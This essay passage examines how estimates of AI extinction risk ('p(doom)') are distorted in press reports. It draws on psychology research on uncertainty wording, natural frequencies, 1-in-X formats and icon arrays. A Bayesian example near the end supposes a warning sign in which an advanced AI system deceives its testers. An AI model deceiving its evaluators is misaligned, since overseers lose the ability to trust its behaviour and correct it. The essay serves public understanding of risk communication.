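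| The Irish Times | a "whistleblower" researcher's | more than 10% | by 2030 |
| L'Express | Jacob Coxon's | 10% | within 10 years |

If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, a 10 percent total would mean about a 4 percent chance of extinction before the 2030 World Cup. In that case, by moving the deadline up to the World Cup, the column made the near-term risk look two and a half times as large. Hubinger didn't say how the risk was spread, and he might think most of it comes early or late.

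The word "calculate" can make a personal estimate sound like a measurement. Axios told its readers that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction. L'Express listed some of the figures and asked how anyone can calculate such a thing. That is a good question about a calculation, but Hubinger had not claimed to have made one. Axios did add that inside a lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If Hubinger's colleagues hear "10 percent" as "I can't rule this out, and the chance isn't tiny", the public and the lab understand the same number quite differently.

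These few reports were chosen because they differ from the post, so they can't show how common such changes were. But most of the changes are in headlines, summaries and later retellings, and many people read only the headline.

Conditions can get lost in the same way. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, spoke at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026. NDTV's headline, *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, has no condition. But in the article's second sentence, Turner adds, "It depends on what we do next," and he later says his warning is about what happens if companies keep building AI the way they do now.

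### The Newsnight interview

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about the estimate. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he believed there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. He said this was extremely hard to estimate because people had never before made beings that might soon be smarter than they are. He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. He considered 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", but said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

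Derbyshire replied that he had just said 10 percent didn't seem unreasonable. He said yes, and she answered, "Wow... oh my God." Newsnight's post on X, which NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, opens with these three remarks. The part about nobody knowing how to estimate the risk comes earlier in the interview, and people who scroll past the post won't see it.

Derbyshire didn't misquote Hinton. She kept the phrase "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and he could have repeated his caveat when she gave him the chance. But in his first answer, he was confident enough to reject 1 percent and not confident enough to offer a figure of his own. That position is coherent, much like Irving's before he took the middle, though it is also contentious, since the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by AI this century at less than 1 percent. After the restatement,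 only the 10 percent remains, and a Nobel laureate has said yes to it.

### Uncertainty in the speaker and uncertainty in the world

*Variants of Uncertainty* (1982), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes a distinction that is lost when "I personally think" becomes "there is". People may attribute uncertainty to the world, as with the result of a football match or the behaviour of a volcano, or to themselves, as when someone thinks that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe but wouldn't swear to it. In the second case the doubt is about the speaker's knowledge, since the mountain's height isn't a matter of chance.

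P(doom) contains both kinds of uncertainty. Whether today's methods could align a superintelligence is more like the question about Mont Blanc, because it probably has an answer that nobody knows yet. Whether governments would step in after a serious accident is more like the football match. A single percentage combines the two, and the listener has to decide which kind she is hearing about.

The wording of a probability can give readers a clue about the kind of uncertainty it expresses. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016), by Gülden Ülkümen, Craig Fox and Bertram Malle, compares confidence statements, such as "I am 90% sure", with likelihood statements, such as "I'd say there is a 90% chance". In two years of New York Times articles, writers tended to use confidence statements for things a person could know and likelihood statements for things that seemed random. Participants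 showed the same pattern when they chose the more natural of two sentences.

In another of their studies, speakers used both kinds of statement about the same events. After a confidence statement, listeners tended to think that the speaker had reasoned about this particular case or had a feeling of knowing the answer. After a likelihood statement, they tended to think of relative frequencies and of an outcome outside the speaker's control. The last two studies, in which participants completed sentences and put numbers on such statements, had similar results.

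If this carries over to AI, "there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" will lead listeners to imagine that somebody has counted cases, when there are no such past cases to count. Adding "I think" might not prevent this. The likelihood statements in these studies included "I'd say" and "I believe" and still suggested frequencies, so the word "chance" may mislead listeners more than the missing "I" does. However, an English speaker with a low credence has little choice but to say "chance". "I'm 90 percent sure" sounds ordinary, while "I'm 10 percent sure that AI will kill everyone" sounds strange, so a worried researcher will usually say "a 10 percent chance".

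In *There Is a 60% Probability, but I Am 70% Certain* (2016), Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen compared how people respond to "I am X% certain" and to impersonal statements such as "It is X% certain" or "There is an X% probability". When the statements were about how long a task would take, people took the impersonal versions as a sign of a more reliable estimate and needed a lower percentage before they would advise someone to act on it. In conversations about football, the "I am certain" version made the speaker seem more personally interested in the result.

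By analogy, a journalist who changes "I think" to "there is" could make an estimate sound better founded and more urgent without changing the number. The size of this effect is unknown, because listeners have a rough idea of how people forecast task times and football matches, but not of how they forecast extinction.

In 2017, Marie Juanchich, whose work on rain forecasts came up earlier, and her colleagues Amélie Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Miroslav Sirota compared "I am uncertain" with "It is uncertain", changing only the pronoun and its verb. The wording changed in a similar way between Hubinger's post and Gaydio's first line, though neither they nor the other psychologists here studied forecasts of AI extinction. The experiment proposed earlier, with its "10 percent sure" group, would show whether the difference between the two kinds of wording persists when the event is human extinction and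 the percentage is low.

### Real measurements of opinion

Some p(doom) figures come from measurement, with samples and margins of error. Readers can easily forget that these figures measure what people or programs answer when asked about extinction, not how likely extinction is.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He took the question, which specifies no time frame, word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and Kauk compared the answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had received the same question.

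| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5 to 15.8% | 0 to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

A reader could easily take this for 241 experts who have reached a consensus. If the models were independent estimators, the average would indeed be very precise, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. But they have learned from much the same text, and Kauk says that they probably echo it, including published polls of experts. About 18 percent of the explanations they gave mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like. Shared sources shrink a sample drastically. If the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth only

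n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5 (an assumed value), that is two.

Kauk found one pattern that an echo doesn't obviously explain. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0 percent for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2 percent at the expensive end. Price is a rough stand-in for capability, and he leaves open the possibility that more capable models' estimates reflect some information about what such systems can do. I would not conclude much from this, because newer models are usually more capable at a given price, yet he found no clear link between release date and the estimate. Newer models' estimates were closer together, but he points out that this could come from shared training data.

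He notes that model outputs are not beliefs. So he has measured, fairly reliably, what current language models print in reply to one English question. Future models may well train on reports of his result, which would make their answers even harder to interpret.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the opinions of people at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same survey before and afterwards.

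The audience answered nearly the same question as the models, but were also told to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer was in the "40–60%" band before the event and the "60–80%" band afterwards, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The share of the audience who were "very" or "completely" confident in their answers rose from 17 to 28 percent.

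Kestin and Soares report the later median as 70 percent, but the audience could only choose from seven bands, and 70 is the midpoint of one of them. The lowest band, "under 5%", counts as 2.5 percent even for someone who thinks the chance is one in a million. The middle band was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which made it a natural choice for people who didn't know, and the initial median fell in that band.

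The study has bigger problems, and Kestin and Soares discuss several of them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The speaker was also one of the two researchers, and there was no comparison group. The study shows that a talk can change the views of a willing audience, especially newcomers, but not how long the change lasted. A larger survey of this kind would measure people's opinions more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the danger.

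### Is the number itself the problem?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in the 2026 introduction to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that, at least when governments are the audience, the main effect of p(doom) is to disguise vague intuitions and fears "through a facade of quantification". They think people have learned to trust a risk with a number more than one without, because most of the probabilities they see come from a tested method, such as an insurer's records. People then extend that trust to guesses stated as probabilities. Big Technology, an industry newsletter, calls the risk completely unquantifiable and says that adding a percentage makes such predictions "seem math-based".

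The press reports above partly support them. A journalist who writes "calculate" assumes that a method produced the number. Løhre and Teigen's results also suggest that a percentage sounds more reliable when it is stated impersonally than when it is stated as a personal judgment. But those results concern how a number is worded, and they don't show that a worried researcher would mislead people less by giving no number.

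The alternative to giving a number is a phrase such as "serious risk", which people can interpret very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Because they had all agreed on the phrase, nobody had noticed that they meant different odds.

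If every AI researcher said "serious risk", the public could not tell someone at 2 percent from someone at 50, or notice when a researcher's estimate changed. Robins's two figures, given to two decimal places, look too precise, but they show that his estimate rose fivefold in a year. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher quoted in the Irish Times column, treats the spread of forecasts as evidence against all of them. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," she writes, after comparing one group's 30.5 percent with another's 0.38 percent. She can make that argument only because the forecasters gave numbers.

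A government that refuses to quantify a risk still implies a number through its decisions. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and the government values a life at a modest $1 million. Eight billion lives are then worth $8,000 trillion, and the programme pays for itself if the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. A government that turns it down is acting as if the risk were smaller than that. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly object that the "tenth" is also a guess, and that the same arithmetic could justify spending billions on a defence against aliens. I think that defeats the arithmetic as a way to set a budget, but it doesn't make "serious risk" a better phrase.

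A decade without catastrophe would give almost no evidence about whether a 10 percent estimate was too high, which limits how far anyone can be held to such a number. Still, a number lets people check whether a researcher's estimates are consistent with each other and change when her reasons do, which is hard to do with a phrase. Narayanan and Kapoor want the people who receive these estimates, especially policymakers, to know that no validated method produced them. They don't ask AI safety advocates to stop using probabilities, and a journalist can tell readers about the lack of a validated method without removing the figure.

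### One headline, rewritten

The CBS News headline, "Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'", is better than many. It credits a researcher and keeps "more than". It lacks his name, the deadline and any hint of where the number came from, and the "could" blurs the event. A version with all of these might be:

> **Personal judgement of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger: more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years**
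>
> *He cites the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, and has no statistics to go on*

The basis comes first because editors short of space tend to cut from the end. "Chance" stays, despite Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, because readers might stumble over "more than 10% sure".

This rewrite is untested. Readers might skip "personal judgement" as easily as they skip "I think", or wrongly take it as permission to ignore the warning. In a simple trial, researchers could show each person one of the two headlines and ask how Hubinger arrived at his figure, with "from records of past cases", "from a computer model" and "from his own opinion" among the answers. The rewritten headline is also one and a half times as long as the original, and a phone screen may cut off "within ten years".

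## Whether natural frequencies can be adapted to an event with no frequency

Doctors and journalists are often advised to explain risk with counts of people instead of percentages. Counts help in medicine, but the advice mixes up two techniques. Natural frequencies are counts from one group, split step by step so a reader can see the answer to a conditional question, such as how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. The simple frequency format restates one probability as a count, so "10 percent" becomes "10 out of 100". The best evidence that counts help comes from natural frequencies, but a p(doom) figure is usually a single probability.

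### The screening example

Suppose 1 percent of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 90 percent of the cancers and gives a false alarm to 9 percent of the women without cancer. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer? With percentages, the answer takes Bayes' rule:

P(cancer, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

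Many people, including many doctors, guess something much closer to 90 percent.

With natural frequencies, the problem starts from 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and nine of those test positive. Among the 990 women without cancer, 89 also test positive. So 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer.

The counts require less arithmetic because they already include the rarity of the disease. Only ten women were ill, so only nine have a correct positive test, and the reader adds 9 and 89 to get the total number of positive tests. Counts that start again from 100 for each group lose this advantage. Of 100 women with cancer, 90 test positive, and of 100 women without it, 9 do. A reader who adds 90 and 9 will wrongly conclude that 90 of every 99 women with a positive test have cancer, which is 91 percent.

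Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage introduced the technique in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), using a slightly different version of this problem in which 8 of 103 women who test positive have cancer. Their participants solved 48 percent of such problems when they were stated in frequencies and 22 percent when they were stated in probabilities, according to the review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*.

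Later experiments found lower success rates. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled twenty years of them in a 2017 meta-analysis and found that, on average, 24 percent of participants reached the correct answer with natural frequencies, compared with 4 percent with probabilities. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) examined why the rest still fail. Many of their participants had turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu tested 342 college students and found that the format helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

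The result also depends on which format natural frequencies are compared with. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a preregistered trial with 329 students, compared them with odds. The calculation with odds is short. A positive test is ten times as likely with cancer as without it, so odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99. Even so, 36 percent of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 22 percent with odds. The medical students accounted for most of the difference, and among the psychology students it was not statistically significant.

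### Two formats under one name

Much of the literature uses "natural frequency" for both formats. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks*, a medical article from 2005, gives "a one in five chance" as an example. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, which reports two trials, applies the term to "4 out of 10 people". McDowell and Jacobs (2016) listed clarifying the term among the aims of their meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), from a large review of how to present health numbers, reserves the term for problems like the screening example, because using it for both formats makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is.

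The screening experiments test whether people can combine three numbers. A p(doom) stated alone is a single number, so these experiments don't prove that the public will understand "10 out of 100" better than "10 percent".

Stating a single probability as a count can still help, because the speaker has to say what she is counting. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient leaflets, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". But it finds "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" just as good, since it also names the group. The benefit comes from naming the group, which a writer can do in either format.

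### What happens when people read a count

The evidence on whether people understand a single count better than a percentage is mixed, and the best trial favours percentages. In *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (2011), Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz showed people a table of a drug's effects as percentages, as counts such as "x in 1,000", or as both. People who saw only percentages answered questions about the table best. This result does not refute Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who tested something else, although Woloshin and Schwartz called their counts natural frequencies. The companion article by Ancker and her colleagues, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, lists three less reliable comparisons of counts with percentages. One found no difference, one slightly favoured counts, and one favoured percentages.

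Formats can also change how large a risk feels. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that "10 percent" and "10 out of 100" feel about the same to patients and the general public, and that "1 in 10" feels larger than either. Of 22 findings on this "1-in-X" effect, 16 showed it and 6 did not. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review, counts denominator neglect, the tendency to look at the top number and ignore the bottom one, among the main obstacles to understanding risk. The 1-in-X effect is hard to reconcile with denominator neglect, because people who looked only at the top number would find "10 out of 100" larger than "1 in 10".

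The effect may also reverse for large probabilities. In the 2025 experiment *From numerical to empathy*, the 1-in-X format led people to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Unlike the studies in the review, the experiment also found that people gave higher estimates for a small percentage than for the same number out of 100.

An AI researcher who writes "1 in 10" may therefore sound more alarming than a colleague who writes "10 percent", though neither has more evidence. The format also makes estimates awkward to compare, because a reader who sees "1 in 10" beside "1 in 200" has to notice that the larger number means the smaller risk.

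Counts can have a stronger effect when the event is easy to picture. In a study published in 2000 by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read another expert's estimate of the risk of violence and decided whether to discharge a patient, Mr Jones, from a mental hospital. Some read that patients similar to Mr Jones had a 20 percent probability of committing a violent act, and others read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would do so. Of those who read the percentage, 21 percent refused to discharge him, compared with 41 percent of those who read the count. Mr Jones also seemed more dangerous when the estimate was worded as "Of 100 patients like Mr Jones, 10" than as "10 percent".

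Both versions mentioned patients similar to Mr Jones, so a missing reference class can't explain the difference. Slovic and his colleagues attributed it to mental images, with the percentage making people picture one man who would probably hurt nobody and the count making them picture the violent patients. Extinction by AI is closer to this case than to the risk of a side effect, because films have given people plenty of images of it. "AI destroys 10 out of 100 worlds" could frighten people more than "a 10 percent chance", but apparently nobody has tested this.

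A count of years can also mislead by suggesting that events come on a schedule. Hydrologists use "100-year flood" for a flood so large that it has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year. The chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰), and about 37 centuries in a hundred would pass without any. Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn found in *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (2018) that the 100-year wording encouraged people to believe that another flood is unlikely just after one has occurred and "due" after a long gap.

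If Hubinger's 10 percent were spread evenly over his decade, it would come to about 1 percent a year, which would make extinction by AI roughly a "100-year event". That phrase would be correct by the hydrologists' convention, but readers could easily conclude that they had most of a century left.

### How 2 percent became 1 in 30 million

The format seems to matter even more when people have to produce the number themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public for *Forecasting Existential Risks*, its report on the 2022 tournament. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for experts. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 5 percent.

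The institute then resurveyed people from the same sample. This time it showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each kind of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Answer in percent | Answer as "1 in X", beside examples | Factor between them |
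|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

For AI, that is the difference between 160 million expected deaths and about 270.

Neither 2 percent nor 1 in 30 million can be taken as what the public really thinks, and the result doesn't show which format people understand better. The second survey both changed the answer format and added examples of rare events, so either change could have caused the drop. The same people were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the examples as a hint that their first answers were too high.

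Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the examples in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In a follow-up, his team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. Karger said they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk was very low. In the second case, their answer depended more on the list than on any estimate of the risk.

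Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a wasp or bee sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She thought stings probably killed more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez knew something about how the two risks compare. Comparing extinction by AI with lightning requires an opinion about AI, which is what the survey was trying to measure.

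Asking people to answer with frequencies can probably lower their estimates as well. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study from Scotland, researchers asked people who use avalanche forecasts what probability they associated with words such as "likely". Those who answered with frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered with a percentage chance, and their answers varied more. In the frequency group, 54 percent put "likely" at 50 percent or less, compared with 16 to 18 percent of the others.

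The 1-in-X effect could push in the same direction. If "1 in 50" feels like a bigger risk than "2 percent", a person would have to choose a much larger X to express a slight worry. But that alone could hardly account for a factor of 600,000.

Researchers could separate these causes by assigning people at random to four groups. Two groups would answer in percent and two as "1 in X", and one group of each pair would see the examples, written in the same format as the answer. Everyone would also estimate some risks with known answers, such as dying in a bicycle accident, to show which version people use more accurately. Bad estimates of those risks would be a reason to distrust the format, though good ones would not prove that the same people were right about AI. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the 1-in-X question on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew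 how much the superforecasters' lower percentages and the experts' higher ones also depended on the format.

### One hundred of what?

A writer who wants to restate a 10 percent p(doom) as "10 out of 100" has to decide what the 100 are. None of the four obvious candidates is a set of past cases.

| The 100 | The restated p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Possible futures | In 10 of 100 possible futures, AI kills everyone within ten years. |
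| Forecasts made with the same confidence | Of 100 things that this researcher is 10 percent sure of, 10 happen. |
| Experts | Of 100 experts, 10 believe that AI will kill everyone within ten years. |
| Civilisations | Of 100 civilisations in our position, AI destroys 10 within ten years. |

"Extinction in 10 of 100 possible futures" comes closest to the original. If the researcher means only that she has divided her confidence into 100 equal parts and put ten of them on extinction, this wording adds nothing to her credence. It also reminds the listener that people survive in the other 90 futures. The young woman in Athens who imagined "100 lives" did much the same with rain.

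A listener told that 10 out of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe may think that somebody generated those futures and counted them. Weather forecasters do nearly that for rain, using a computer model, but nobody has such a model of superintelligence. A listener used to medical counts may also assume that the harm would fall on only some people. If a drug harms 10 out of 100 patients, the other 90 are unharmed. But only one of the 100 futures will happen, and if it is one of the 10, nobody benefits from the other 90.

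People who work on AI safety often say "worlds" for futures, as in "worlds where alignment is easy". On a forum where they discuss the subject, one reader asked where this "informal many-world model" came from and what to read about it. Someone replied that the forum's users should stop talking this way. The reply was about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches and every physically possible outcome happens in some of them. Even if that interpretation is right, the replier argued, AI research could kill everyone in every branch that grows out of the present. The replier thought that the habit of talking about worlds in which humanity survives kept people from noticing this.

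The reply identified a real difference, although a credence doesn't depend on quantum mechanics and most people who say "worlds" probably mean possibilities. Suppose a researcher's 10 percent comes entirely from doubt about whether today's alignment methods would work on a superintelligence. The methods would probably either work in every branch or fail in every branch, in which case AI kills people in almost none of the branches where someone builds a superintelligence or in nearly all of them. The 10 percent reflects her uncertainty about which is true, so anyone who takes comfort in imagining survivors in 90 percent of the branches has misunderstood it.

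The version with 100 forecasts follows the remedy that Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed for rain. Applying that remedy literally to AI would mean saying that everyone dies in one out of ten cases when Hubinger makes this prediction. To avoid this absurdity, the other 99 forecasts have to be about other things, such as elections or product launches.

The sentence then adds a claim that the researcher is well calibrated, which was not part of the original credence. A good record on elections or product launches would also be little evidence of good calibration on extinction. A hurried listener might think that ten of the researcher's warnings about AI have already come true.

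Restating a p(doom) as a number of experts is attractive because experts can be counted. But it presents one researcher's probability as the share of experts who expect doom, a mistake listeners are already likely to make.

The count would also depend on whom the writer asked. In a later project that Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, the institute brought together 22 people who were either worried about AI or sceptical of the risk. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question, but their views hardly converged. The midpoint between the groups is about 12.6 percent, which is close to Hubinger's figure but represents neither group's view. A writer could honestly report a count in a separate sentence, such as "of 100 researchers who answered the survey, 40 put the chance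 at 10 percent or more" (an invented result). That would tell readers how common the worry is, but not what Hubinger thinks.

The 100 civilisations at least provide a class of the right kind of event. But the sentence implies that some civilisations fail and others don't, and that ours is typical. Not everybody who says 10 percent believes that. Suppose one researcher thinks that any civilisation at our stage runs a separate 10 percent risk. Another is 90 percent sure that ordinary care can make superintelligence safe and 10 percent sure that nobody could make it safe. The first expects AI to destroy about ten of the 100 civilisations, while the second expects it to destroy either none or all of them. Both have a p(doom) of 10 percent, but "10 of 100 civilisations" describes only the first researcher's view.

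Listeners could also assume that the number is based on astronomy, although nobody has observed another civilisation. And if Slovic and his colleagues were right about images, ten dead planets will make a stronger impression than a percentage.

Of the four, possible futures add the least, provided the speaker says she is imagining them. She could say, "Picture 100 ways the next ten years could go that seem equally likely to me. In ten of them, AI kills everyone." That is longer than "I think there is a 10 percent chance", and nobody has shown that people understand it better, so the extra words may not be worth it for a single figure with no conditions attached.

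### Splitting the futures

Imagined futures become more useful when an estimate has several parts, because the counts show what each percentage is a percentage of, as in the screening example. A researcher might give superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. One report could quote her as saying 10 percent and another as saying 20, and readers would think that she had changed her mind or that one of the reports was wrong. In counts, superintelligence arrives in 50 of 100 futures and kills everyone in 10 of those 50. Readers can then see that the 10 percent is out of all 100 futures and the 20 percent is out of the 50 in which superintelligence arrives.

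Counts can also show how a warning sign should change an estimate. Suppose she imagines 1,000 futures, with extinction in 100 of them. She expects a warning sign, such as an advanced system deceiving its testers, in 80 of those 100 futures and in 180 of the other 900. If the sign appears, 260 futures are left, and AI kills everyone in 80 of them, or about 31 percent. If it doesn't appear, 740 are left, with extinction in 20, or about 3 percent. If a newspaper reported only that the sign "appears in 80 percent of the scenarios that end in extinction", some readers would conclude that the chance of extinction was now 80 percent, the same error people make about a positive mammogram.

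Whether counts of imaginary futures would help people as much as counts of women depends partly on why counts help. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, conclude that researchers largely agree on how to write problems that people can solve but disagree about why the method works. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, set out the two main explanations. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's is that humans evolved to learn about risks by meeting cases one at a time, so their minds handle counts more easily than percentages. The other is that counts let people see which group is part of which, and they then reason out the answer.

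If the evolutionary explanation is right, imaginary futures might work less well, since nobody has met any. But the participants in the screening experiments had only read about the 1,000 women. If natural frequencies help because people can see one group inside another, 80 out of 260 imaginary futures should work about as well as 9 out of 98 women. Apparently, no one has tested this with forecasts about AI. Even if it does work as well, the screening results suggest that most people would get the answer wrong if they had to work it out, so a journalist who uses such counts should also state the result.

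No format can make up for the lack of data behind the AI numbers. A doctor who doubts that 89 healthy women test positive can check the screening programme's records, but the 180 safe futures with a warning sign are the researcher's guess. If she had guessed 90, the same sign would have raised her estimate to 47 percent instead of 31.

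## Whether icon arrays can show the chance of a one-off event

An icon array is a grid of symbols, often 100, in which the proportion of coloured symbols shows a probability. If 8 out of 100 patients have a stroke, the grid has 8 black circles and 92 white ones.

How serious a risk seems can depend on whether a picture also shows the cases where the event doesn't happen. *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) cites research on car tyres in which pictures of only the drivers who had accidents made people willing to pay more for better tyres. When charts also included the drivers who had no accident, the risk seemed less serious than when it was given in numbers.

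### What icon arrays do for patients

Galesic and her colleagues tested icon arrays in Berlin on 59 people aged 62 to 77 and 112 university students. Everyone read about three treatments, including aspirin for people with arterial disease. Half read that aspirin reduces the risk of a stroke or heart attack by 13 percent. The others read that 8 percent of people who didn't take aspirin had one, compared with 7 percent of people who did. Half of each group also saw two grids of 1,000 circles, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients. Participants then estimated how many of 1,000 patients would fall ill with and without each treatment.

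The grids made people more accurate, especially those who had scored low for their age group on a test of basic number skills. Giving both percentages instead of the 13 percent reduction helped more, explaining about 20 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 6 percent for adding the grids.

As with natural frequencies, these results come from a harder task than reading a single p(doom), since people had to compare two risks.

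A second experiment asked the same people to rate how serious the risks of invented cancers felt, with the risks shown either in numbers ("Ten of 100 people who do not get screened die of cancer S") or as a grid. On a 15-point scale, the average rating was 10.3 with numbers and 9.1 with grids. By analogy, an array might make a 10 percent p(doom) feel less alarming than "10 out of 100" does, since the viewer also sees 90 squares in which nothing happens.

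Bar graphs may work as well as icon arrays. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites a systematic review that found both improved understanding, with neither clearly better. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* describes a survey in which people on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs better.

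The choice of icon has had mixed effects. In *Blocks, Ovals, or People*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 1,504 Americans aged 35 to 75 to enter their health data into a heart-risk calculator, which showed each person's risk using one of six kinds of icon: blocks, ovals, smiling and frowning faces, the figures on toilet doors, grey outlines of a head and shoulders, or photographs.

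The correlation between people's sense of their own risk and the risk shown on the screen was 0.30 for ovals and 0.10 for grey outlines. People remembered the gist of their risk better after seeing toilet-door figures or photographs than after seeing blocks. In the team's fuller analysis, perceived risk matched actual risk best with toilet-door figures, but only among people who were good with numbers and graphs. A later experiment with 866 Germans, *Icon Arrays for Medical Risk Communication* (2024), compared smileys with human figures in two colour schemes and found no difference in perceived risk or recall.

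### When there is no group of people

In all these medical arrays, each icon stands for a person. That doesn't work for p(doom), because extinction happens to everyone or to nobody. If a newspaper printed 100 human figures with ten darkened, readers would naturally take it to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. To show a 10% chance of extinction, each icon would have to stand for a possible future of all eight billion people.

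Even a medical icon array requires readers to apply a group's risk to themselves, which *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics*, an experiment with 3,630 adults, calls inherently difficult. In some of its grids, the coloured icons scattered at random, and this animation brought people's sense of their own risk closer to the risk calculator's estimate. But a patient does have a group to start from, because the estimate comes from people whom doctors followed for years.

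Some researchers do apply icon arrays to single events. Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, describe 100 ovals as 100 "cases" and suggest that the same grid could show a 15 percent chance that a business will fail or that rain will spoil a picnic. Each of these is a single event, but there are earlier businesses and picnics to compare it with.

Their own experiments used a game in which students chose whether to defuse a bomb. With a 10 percent chance of an explosion, for example, a student could win 10 points or lose 40, 90 or 140, so the gamble on average gained 5 points, broke even or lost 5. Students who saw the chance as a grid earned no more points than those who saw a percentage. Students took fewer risks when the red icons were scattered across the grid than when they were grouped together, apparently because scattered icons looked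 more numerous. A designer who scatters the ten dark squares in an AI array could therefore make the same estimate look larger.

### Displays built for a single event

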